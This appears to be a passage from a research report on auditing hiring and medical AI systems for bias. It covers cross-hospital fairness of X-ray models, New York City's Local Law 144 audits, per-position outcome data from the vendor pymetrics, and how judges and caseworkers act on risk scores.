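The direction of age bias was also fairly consistent. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models, all from 2025 or later, on simulated vacancies in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. All ten models called back older applicants less often, but the difference ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. From a baseline callback rate of 50%, those two differences would give impact ratios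 of 0.98 and 0.75. An auditor who knew only that an employer used one of these models could guess the direction of the bias, but not whether the model would fail the four-fifths rule.

Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for a score from 1 to 10 for a single applicant, and found a similar pattern. They found larger differences when they compared each model with its base version, the version before developers train it to follow instructions and behave well. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap in its base version and a gap of 10 points after this training. A bias test on a base model is therefore weak evidence about the finished model, and a test on the finished model may also be weak evidence once a deployer trains it further on its own data.

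A bias found in a reported test does not always have the same direction in use. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and Kreiss (2025) in which small changes to a prompt often shifted or reversed a bias. They also cite Sivakaminathan and Musi (2026), who found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it screened résumés. An employer's advertisement could therefore affect which group a model favours.

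### From one hospital to another

Medical imaging allows a more direct test, because several hospitals have released large collections of X-rays together with patients' sex, age and sometimes race. Researchers can measure a model's fairness on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data and then on patients from elsewhere.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect one of three conditions or a healthy chest. They tested the models on other X-rays from Boston and on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by how much the rate of missed illness, the more harmful error, differed between groups.

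They compared the results for 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic, such as age. In every combination, models that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three the link was positive but weak. The link was stronger in the other eight, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, compared by age. Fairness in Boston would therefore have helped a hospital choose a model in about half of the combinations, but misled it in nearly a third.

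One model was moved in the other direction, from California to Boston. In California, the rates at which it misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate was 3.9 points higher than in California for women but only 0.8 points higher for men. This closely fits the definition of deployment-context bias. A model card reporting the California result would have been accurate but would not have shown the gap in Boston.

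Yang and colleagues also looked for a measure that developers could calculate on their own data and that would predict fairness on outside data better than the fairness gap does. They tried to predict each patient's race, sex or age from the numbers a model computes internally from the X-ray. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic, the models for which this prediction was least accurate had smaller fairness gaps on the outside data, on average, than the models with the smallest gap on the developer's own data.

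In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks edited open models as they ran so that the models' internal numbers no longer encoded a candidate's race or gender. This reduced every gap they tested to below 2.5 points, including gaps that had remained when the models were instructed not to discriminate. A provider's record of such an edit, or of how much a model encodes about race and sex, may therefore be more useful to an auditor than another good result on a simple test. The edit would still not prevent a gap that arises because an employer's applicants differ from those in the test. In medicine, the edit can also be a mistake because sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer.

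A later experiment found that a bias test can miss a gap because of the metric it uses. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the same Boston and Californian collections. Developers often report AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks images with a condition above images without it, without using a threshold. Within each hospital, no model had a significant race gap in AUROC. But when each model applied one threshold to all patients, 107 models had a significant race gap in false alarms in Boston and 54 did in California.

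For every 100 images without the condition, the typical model gave 12 more false alarms for the racial group with the most than for the group with the fewest at the Boston hospital, and 6 more at the Californian one. Some of the difference between hospitals may be because the Boston data had four racial groups and the Californian data three, since the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups. The models were also trained on images from both hospitals, so the experiment did not test how they would perform at a new one. It does show that the same model with the same threshold can have quite different gaps in two places.

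When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the patients of all the hospitals, 40 models appeared to have a race gap in AUROC, although none had a significant gap within either hospital. An auditor who read only the combined figures would have blamed the models for differences that may have come from the hospitals. Reading only each hospital's AUROC would have avoided this mistake but missed the false alarms. Finding no significant gap in AUROC is also weak evidence of equality, because in Boston the test could usually detect only gaps larger than about 0.08.

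A model's overall accuracy does not show whether it works equally well for different groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general medical-imaging model with radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. The model recognised three conditions at least as well as the radiologists, but its results differed more between groups of patients than theirs did.

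Developers seldom publish the tests an auditor would need to judge whether a system that is fair in testing stays fair in use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Only 27 tested the system at a hospital that had not supplied training data, and 11 compared results between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require developers to test AI systems at an outside hospital.

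### What simulated settings leave out

Most of the hiring experiments change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. This isolates the effect of apparent race or gender, but it removes any differences in the qualifications or work histories of real applicants. A name-swapping test would therefore find no gap in the earlier screening system that sorted applicants by work history, even though the impact ratio at the second employer was 0.57. A test can also find a gap where selection rates are equal, as when a model gives women a five-point advantage at an employer where their work histories would otherwise put them five points behind.

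The experiments also measure only the model's output, before a recruiter follows or overrules it. The hospital experiments use real patients' images, but no doctor acted on the results. The measured gaps could therefore be larger or smaller than those in actual interviews and diagnoses.

Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can pass a simple bias test and then favour one group when an employer adds a paragraph about its culture to the prompt. They chose details that seemed realistic but did not draw them at random from the prompts employers use, so an auditor cannot use their results to estimate how common the problem is among employers.

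## Reviews of the bias audits published under New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer or employment agency that screens people with an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website.

Auditors calculate statistics for these audits, usually from outcome data, so the audits themselves are not documentation-based. However, job applicants, regulators and other employers considering the same tool seldom see the data behind the published summary. Anyone who relies on that summary is in much the same position as an auditor who relies on a provider's test report.

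### What the auditor must calculate

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The rule's sample table contains 23 impact ratios for about 2,570 applicants. The auditor must also state how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown. The audits do not cover age, so they would miss the age bias that Bone and colleagues found.

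For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Few employers would use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the reported ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.33. In a January 2023 comment on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, Holistic AI, which later carried out many of the audits, raised a related concern that scores forming two clusters could make the measure misleading.

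An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure, because it depends on the group's share of the data rather than its size. In a pool of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a precise estimate. In the rule's second sample table, which has 168 applicants, a group of eight is too large to leave out. The auditor must still publish an excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

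The law sets no pass mark for bias audits. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, under city guidance, employers do not have to act on an audit's results, although they are still subject to anti-discrimination law.

### When an employer may use other data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool. It may pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum for an employer's share of the pooled data.

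In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of data, enough for its own audit, may use either that data or a pool that includes it. An employer with a bad ratio could therefore choose the pool, where other employers' results might hide its own.

The rule defines test data as any data that are not historical. Auditors may use test data only when there are too few historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit". The rule does not say how many applicants would be enough. The phrase is also confusing because significance is a property of a result, and a tool with no gap between groups should seldom produce a significant one, however many people it assesses. An auditor who uses test data must explain why and describe where they came from.

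### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They counted the results for one tool and one position as one audit, so a report can contain several. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

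Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. Some auditors had produced the test data with a random number generator. Random scores do not reflect how a tool treats anyone, and groups should differ only by chance. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

When reports used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits or the date of the tool's first use in 86%, although the law requires that date. A reader who doesn't know the job cannot judge whether a result applies to warehouse staff or accountants.

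In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier study of 13 reports, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in the city's sample table had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would have at least one ratio that low. Some of the low ratios come from very small groups. In the sample table, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

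The 53% does not mean that half of the tools were biased. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate, while the rest had no clear pattern.

Auditors also interpreted the impact ratio differently. By definition it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, mostly because of how auditors combined results before choosing the comparison group. The same ratio may therefore mean different things in different reports.

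### Identical results at different employers

Gerchick and colleagues found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. To count as duplicates, two entries had to match on the tool, the group and the number of applications, and generally also on the impact ratio and the dates of the data.

Some duplicate results appeared in reports from different employers. Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, for example, posted 2023 audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that contained the same table of results by sex. The researchers thought these reports and those from JetBlue and Citizens probably drew on the same underlying analyses. Other duplicates appeared within a single report, where a group's results stayed the same even though the selection threshold had changed. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits with duplicates. The researchers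 could not establish the cause, which might be permitted data pooling, a shared audit or coincidence.

Pooling would be a lawful explanation for the identical figures, but a reader can't use them to tell two employers apart, just as a reader can't with a shared model card. Counts of reports should include each set of duplicates only once.

Repeating an audit every year does not guarantee new evidence. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

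### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, demographic data were missing for some applicants, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let a_app be the number of applicants known to belong to group a, a_sel the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to group a, its true selection rate SR would lie between two limits:

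a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio.

The city's sample table can serve as an example. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%), so the reported ratio is 0.84. A note adds that the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If race is missing for all 250, the limits for Black applicants are

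170 / 640 = 0.266 and 420 / 640 = 0.656

and the ratio to the White rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. It would take only 22 Black applicants among the 250, all of them rejected, to bring the ratio below 0.8.

The range depends on what a reader assumes or knows about the missing applicants:

| The 250 applicants of unknown race | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could be Black | 0.51 | 1.27 |
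| 38 are Black, the same share as among known applicants | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Any number could be Black, but the tool selected 120 of the 250 | 0.63 | 1.10 |

The third row shows how useful one extra number would be. Employers could easily supply it because they know whom the tool selected, even when they don't know those people's race.

In the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest. They preferred the 70% figure because it required the least guesswork and because earlier research suggested that the mix was unlikely to be the same.

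Both percentages measure how often a published report leaves open the possibility that a tool fails the four-fifths rule. They don't estimate how many tools fail it, since both lower limits assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. The first method doesn't give the absolute worst case, because it keeps the comparison group's rate fixed. In the sample table, if 80 of the missing people were Native American applicants whom the tool had selected and 170 were Black applicants whom it had rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.37.

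Some vendors and auditors ignored such gaps when describing these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### Employers that published nothing

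The 116 audits are also an unrepresentative sample of the tools in use. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, but according to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

Many of these companies may not have had to publish. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched employers' websites and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider cannot tell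 whether it has broken the law or falls outside it.

This discretion may also explain why 96% of the ratios in those reports were above 0.8. An employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is out of scope, which would make the published ratios better than typical. Wright and colleagues have no data on the unpublished results, so the size of this effect is unknown. The published reports were also hard to find, because employers put them in different parts of their websites. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

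For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed from employers and vendors. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a company acting in bad faith could choose favourable data and still comply. The sample was small, but the random test data and the ratios above 1 also suggest that the law left room for interpretation.

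### What the state found when it checked enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In one test, the caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

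The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Careful reading of the documents therefore revealed potential violations that a superficial review had missed. But potential breaches of the auditing rules do not establish whether any tool treated applicants unfairly. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

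Timko and Schmidt summarise the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the silent duplicates. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This offers little reassurance, because most of the test complaints never reached the department. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

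Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

The audit rules had not changed by July 2026, when the department's page still listed the 2023 version. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change the rules for private employers' audits.

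### Replies from auditors, and how to improve the reports

Auditors who defend the law usually describe it as a first step. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* calls specifying such an audit "a herculean task" and expects the city's attempt to yield valuable lessons. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024) describe the required tests as a minimum set, and their auditing firm treats them as one part of a broader bias audit. This is a reasonable defence of the law, but it does not justify a vendor presenting the minimum tests as proof of fairness.

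The law has also produced audit reports that generally give selection rates by sex and race, which model cards seldom do. Half of the audits include a result that could embarrass the employer. A commenter on the draft rule argued in the tools' favour that recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds leave no record that anyone could audit. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 might be fairer than the recruiters it replaced, but the required statistics don't compare the two.

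Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws:

1. Employers should submit audits to a central public collection and post them at a standard web address.
2. Old audits should stay available.
3. Reports should be machine-readable and give the tool's version, its date of first use and the period of the data.
4. Auditors should cover more groups, such as older and disabled people.
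5. Auditors should get more access to the tool.
6. Reports should give results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and limits like those above.
7. Auditors should explain how they combined data, and measure gaps across the whole range of scores.
8. Clear guidelines should govern any overall verdict.
9. Employers should disclose who reviewed the results and how they respond to bias.
10. Employers should register an audit before using a tool, and the agency should visibly enforce the law.

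The sixth and seventh would help most with bias at a particular employer, because they would show how uncertain a ratio is and whether it holds at the employer's own threshold. But none of the ten explicitly requires separate results for each employer or job, so pooled results could still hide an employer's own ratio, even if they are well explained.

The usual reason for pooling is that single jobs attract too few applicants. The hospital group NYU Langone, arguing against a waiting period before employers could use a tool, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 per position. That is too few to calculate a useful ratio for each position, but the total is more than enough for the employer as a whole. An auditor could also group similar jobs to get figures for nurses, say, or clerical staff.

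## Outcome data from systems in use

The New York reports seldom give results for a single job. For one hiring vendor, pymetrics, researchers have obtained such results for hundreds of jobs. Another team had already audited the vendor's code and documents, so readers can compare the two kinds of evidence for the same product.

pymetrics sells a screening test made up of short online games, which measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from other people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play the games as those employees do. It does not use an applicant's name, race or CV.

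### What the documents contained

A reader without special access could learn quite a lot about how pymetrics tested for bias. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes a company patent that contains detailed test results for several groups, based on data from several customers. It also describes a free software tool that checks models against the US guidelines. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it proactively removed bias from each of its algorithms. The white paper also compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car before anyone drives it.

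The comparison with cars is less reassuring than it sounds. A crash test is useful because the customer drives the same type of car that was tested. An employer also uses the model that the vendor tested, but uses it on different people.

### An audit of the code

In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' screening product. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the auditors tried to stay independent. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university and had paid in full before it received the findings. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

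The auditors had access to much more than documents. They spent a day with staff, read internal manuals and the source code, and watched a data scientist build and release a model. They also received seven completed notebooks, the working files in which data scientists build and test a client's model. Of these, pymetrics had picked five at random from the previous six months. Only one of the seven came with its data, and the auditors concentrated on it.

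Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", which usually contains over 10,000 past players who stated their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group. To pass, the model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, at two different cut-off scores. The auditors examined five aspects of this process:

- The code calculated the ratios correctly for men, women and five racial or ethnic categories.
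- The models did not use race or sex as inputs.
- The auditors tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on a client's employees. The software either blocked the model or removed the bias.
- Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. But a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist made this unlikely.
- The software replaced missing game results with the median, and some groups had more missing results than others. This had no substantive effect on the impact ratios.

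The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed. According to their page *Algorithm Audits*, their main question was whether the code faithfully implemented the process described in the company's documentation.

The auditors ran their own tests, so the audit went beyond documentation. But they did not examine any model's results for applicants to the job it was built for. They agreed to leave out the company's annual back-tests, which recalculate the ratios for real applicants. They also left out combined groups, such as Black women.

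Wilson and colleagues recognised that they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled the people who might apply for a particular job. They found it somewhat reassuring, but no guarantee, that the group's members came from 191 countries and that pymetrics had built models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. A job's applicants might still differ from the bias group for an enormous number of reasons, they noted. They considered back-testing a reasonable safeguard, but they had not audited it, so their reassurance about bias in use depended on an unaudited procedure.

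That procedure was good as written. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full audit report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reproduces the company's written instructions for testing. Staff were to select the data for one position and location, leave out groups below 2% of the data, calculate the impact ratios and test whether the differences were significant, then repeat this for every combination of position and location. An auditor who read these instructions could have asked for the results.

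The audit report's summary states that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". A buyer could take this as a statement about its own applicants, which the audit's scope does not support. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presents the case as accountable AI "done well". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, however, concludes from early published audits of hiring systems that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

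### The vendor's own analysis

pymetrics also analysed results from use. Its researchers found no differences between groups that would prompt scrutiny under US discrimination law, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. The analysis covered about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers. On average, the recommendation rate for Black candidates was 0.93 times the rate for White candidates.

The company also published the standard deviation of this ratio, which was 0.10 across the 52 models with enough Black candidates. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 10% of them, or five models, would be below 0.8, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the average. Some of the spread was probably due to chance, so this does not prove that five models were biased. But it gave an auditor a good reason to ask for the 52 separate ratios, which the company had already used to calculate the standard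 deviation.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. They contain 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could review the results before publication and have confidential information removed, but it could not veto them.

The pooled records support the vendor's conclusion. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above 0.8.

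The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference had to be statistically significant:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] ≥ 1.96

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, but z is 1.93, so the position does not count. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z is 2.73, so the position counts.

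Testing hundreds of positions creates another problem. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if every model were fair. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. With m tests, the result in place k is significant if its p-value, or that of any result further down the list, satisfies

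p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to at most 5%. The larger example above has a p-value of about 0.006, which among 772 tests would count as significant only if roughly a hundred results were at least as strong.

They also followed US guidance by excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis for Black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact before the correction and 82 (10.62%) after it. The researchers use the lower figure but note that the higher one may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

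The 82 positions were popular, attracting 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications there would have gone forward. This implies an average gap of 29 percentage points, five times the gap between Black and White applicants in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of their applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts the combined shortfall for the two groups at about 40,000 recommendations.

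The Northeastern auditors had left out combined groups, such as Black women. Of all applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, although few positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole.

Grouping similar jobs together would not have revealed most of this:

| Occupation | Average impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
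|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| All, including others | 0.84 | 772 | 82 |

Each of these occupations passes the four-fifths rule on average, although one in six computing positions fails it. Among the occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8, and only eight positions in that group were large enough to test for Black applicants. An auditor who groups jobs to get larger samples should therefore also check the largest jobs individually.

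### Was it the model or the setting?

If pymetrics followed its own procedure, each of the 82 positions used a model that had passed the four-fifths rule on the bias group and then failed it among real applicants. Where the gap had no good justification, this would be deployment-context bias. The Northeastern audit makes that explanation plausible, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed and selected its models, so they could not check each model's earlier result. pymetrics also changed its bias tests for some clients, and the auditors made no claims about those versions.

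A more direct check would compare the same model at different employers. The records include 42 models used for positions at more than one company, but the study does not report how each model's impact ratio varied across companies. Other researchers may find it hard to make this comparison, because the agreement gave access only until the end of 2025 and required the team to delete the data within a day of its expiry.

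Fuller documents could have indicated which models were at risk, though they could not have identified the 82 positions in advance, because the company did not yet know who would apply. The company's manuals report the bias test as pass or fail, so a model with a ratio of 0.81 gets the same mark as one with a ratio of 0.98, although a small change in the applicants could push the first below 0.8. An auditor with the exact ratios could have requested outcome data from use for the models that had barely passed.

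The back-test results would have been even more useful. They would have been documents in the auditor's file, but their content would have come from the models' use. The company may also have found some of the 82 problems itself and replaced the models, since the records would still include applications from before the replacement.

An auditor who checks only a few models can also miss adverse impact by chance. If 10.6% of positions have an adverse impact, the chance that seven chosen at random include none of them is 0.894⁷, or 46%. So the Northeastern team could easily have missed the problem even with outcome data for all seven models. An auditor would need 27 random positions, each with enough applicants to test, to reduce that chance below 5%.

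### What the records leave open

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. pymetrics had told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures may be right, because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect the data. But an auditor who relied on the survey figure would have expected much more complete records.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to underestimate the total adverse impact, since they could not count all the affected applicants or test the smallest positions. That is reasonable for the total, but for a single position the missing data could cause either an overestimate or an underestimate, as in the New York audits, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

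The study also cannot explain the gaps. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, stressed that they had no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game, for example, uses balloon popping to measure players' tolerance for risk, which may look different in someone who has lived in poverty. She also suspects that the employees whose results trained the models were not very diverse. An auditor could check the second explanation from a vendor's files if they recorded those employees' race, but the auditors note that employers may be unwilling to share this information.

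Neither team measured whether people who did well in the games would do well in the job, so their results don't show whether the gaps were justified. Wilson and colleagues considered this question beyond their expertise and urged pymetrics to publish its confidential validation studies. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on applicants' quality. Under US law, adverse impact is only a first step towards showing that an employer broke the law.

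Settling this question requires data on what happened to applicants later. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* proposes comparing groups after adjusting for risk, but acknowledges that the method needs a recorded outcome, which analysts sometimes lack. Bana says employers should ideally let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. Employers would have to interview some weaker candidates, but they would learn whether the screening predicts anything useful.

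The findings also come from one vendor that assessed applicants with games, so they may not apply to tools that screen CVs. Many applicants were in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule may have no legal force. The analysis treats every recommendation as a yes or no, although some clients divided applicants into three or five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a different impact ratio from the study's.

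These limits don't weaken the case for measuring each position separately. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this to regulators and auditors, and note that New York City's example of pooling employers' data may conflict with their advice. In the interview with Smith, Rishi Bommasani added that vendors should report adverse impact for each model and employers should ask for it before buying. A first-time buyer would still receive other employers' figures but could at least see how much those figures varied.

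### People who act on the scores

The pymetrics records end with a recommendation, so an auditor would also need to know what recruiters did with it to learn how applicants fared. The best-known field studies of people who use such scores come from courts and child welfare. They cover decisions made between the early 2000s and 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain useful because the researchers could compare scores with what officials decided.

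In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that racial disparities in bail decisions grew after the change. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with a larger White population also followed the new default more often.

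A simple example shows how overrides can create a gap. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of both Black and White defendants, and judges release nobody else. If they follow the recommendation for 90% of the White defendants and 75% of the Black defendants, the release rates are

White: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Black: 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for actual decisions is 0.83.

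An auditor could not have predicted this result from even a perfect technical file on Kentucky's risk score. The law would have shown that judges could override the default, which was a reason to look at their decisions, but it would not have shown whom they would override it for. Court records broken down by race, score and county could have shown that.

In Virginia, judges received a risk score when sentencing people for certain nonviolent felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but often departed from the tool's recommendations, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants, whom it rated as high risk. Racial disparities did not change statewide, but sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for White defendants in the courts that appeared to use the tool most.

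Documents would have been more helpful here, but they could also have misled an auditor. The scoring sheet added points for youth, so an auditor could have predicted longer sentences for young people if judges followed the tool, but judges' leniency toward young people offset much of that effect. The sheet didn't show which courts would rely on the score most, so an auditor could not have predicted the racial pattern from it. As with pymetrics, the system-wide figure hid differences between the places that used the tool.

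The people using a tool can also reduce its disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect or abuse. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a simulation in which decisions followed the score alone. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children was 20 percentage points in the simulation and 9 points in the actual decisions. In interviews, the workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

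An auditor with the tool's test results might have overestimated the disparity in use. In Kentucky, an auditor who looked only at the score would have missed disparities that the judges added. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the gap in use is larger or smaller than the gap in the vendor's tests just from knowing that a human makes the final decision. The description of human oversight in an EU technical file is not enough to determine this without figures on how often people override the system, and for whom.

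Newer research on hiring is also mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates. They also cite a 2024 study by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, who found that at a large company, human judgements informed by algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgements alone.

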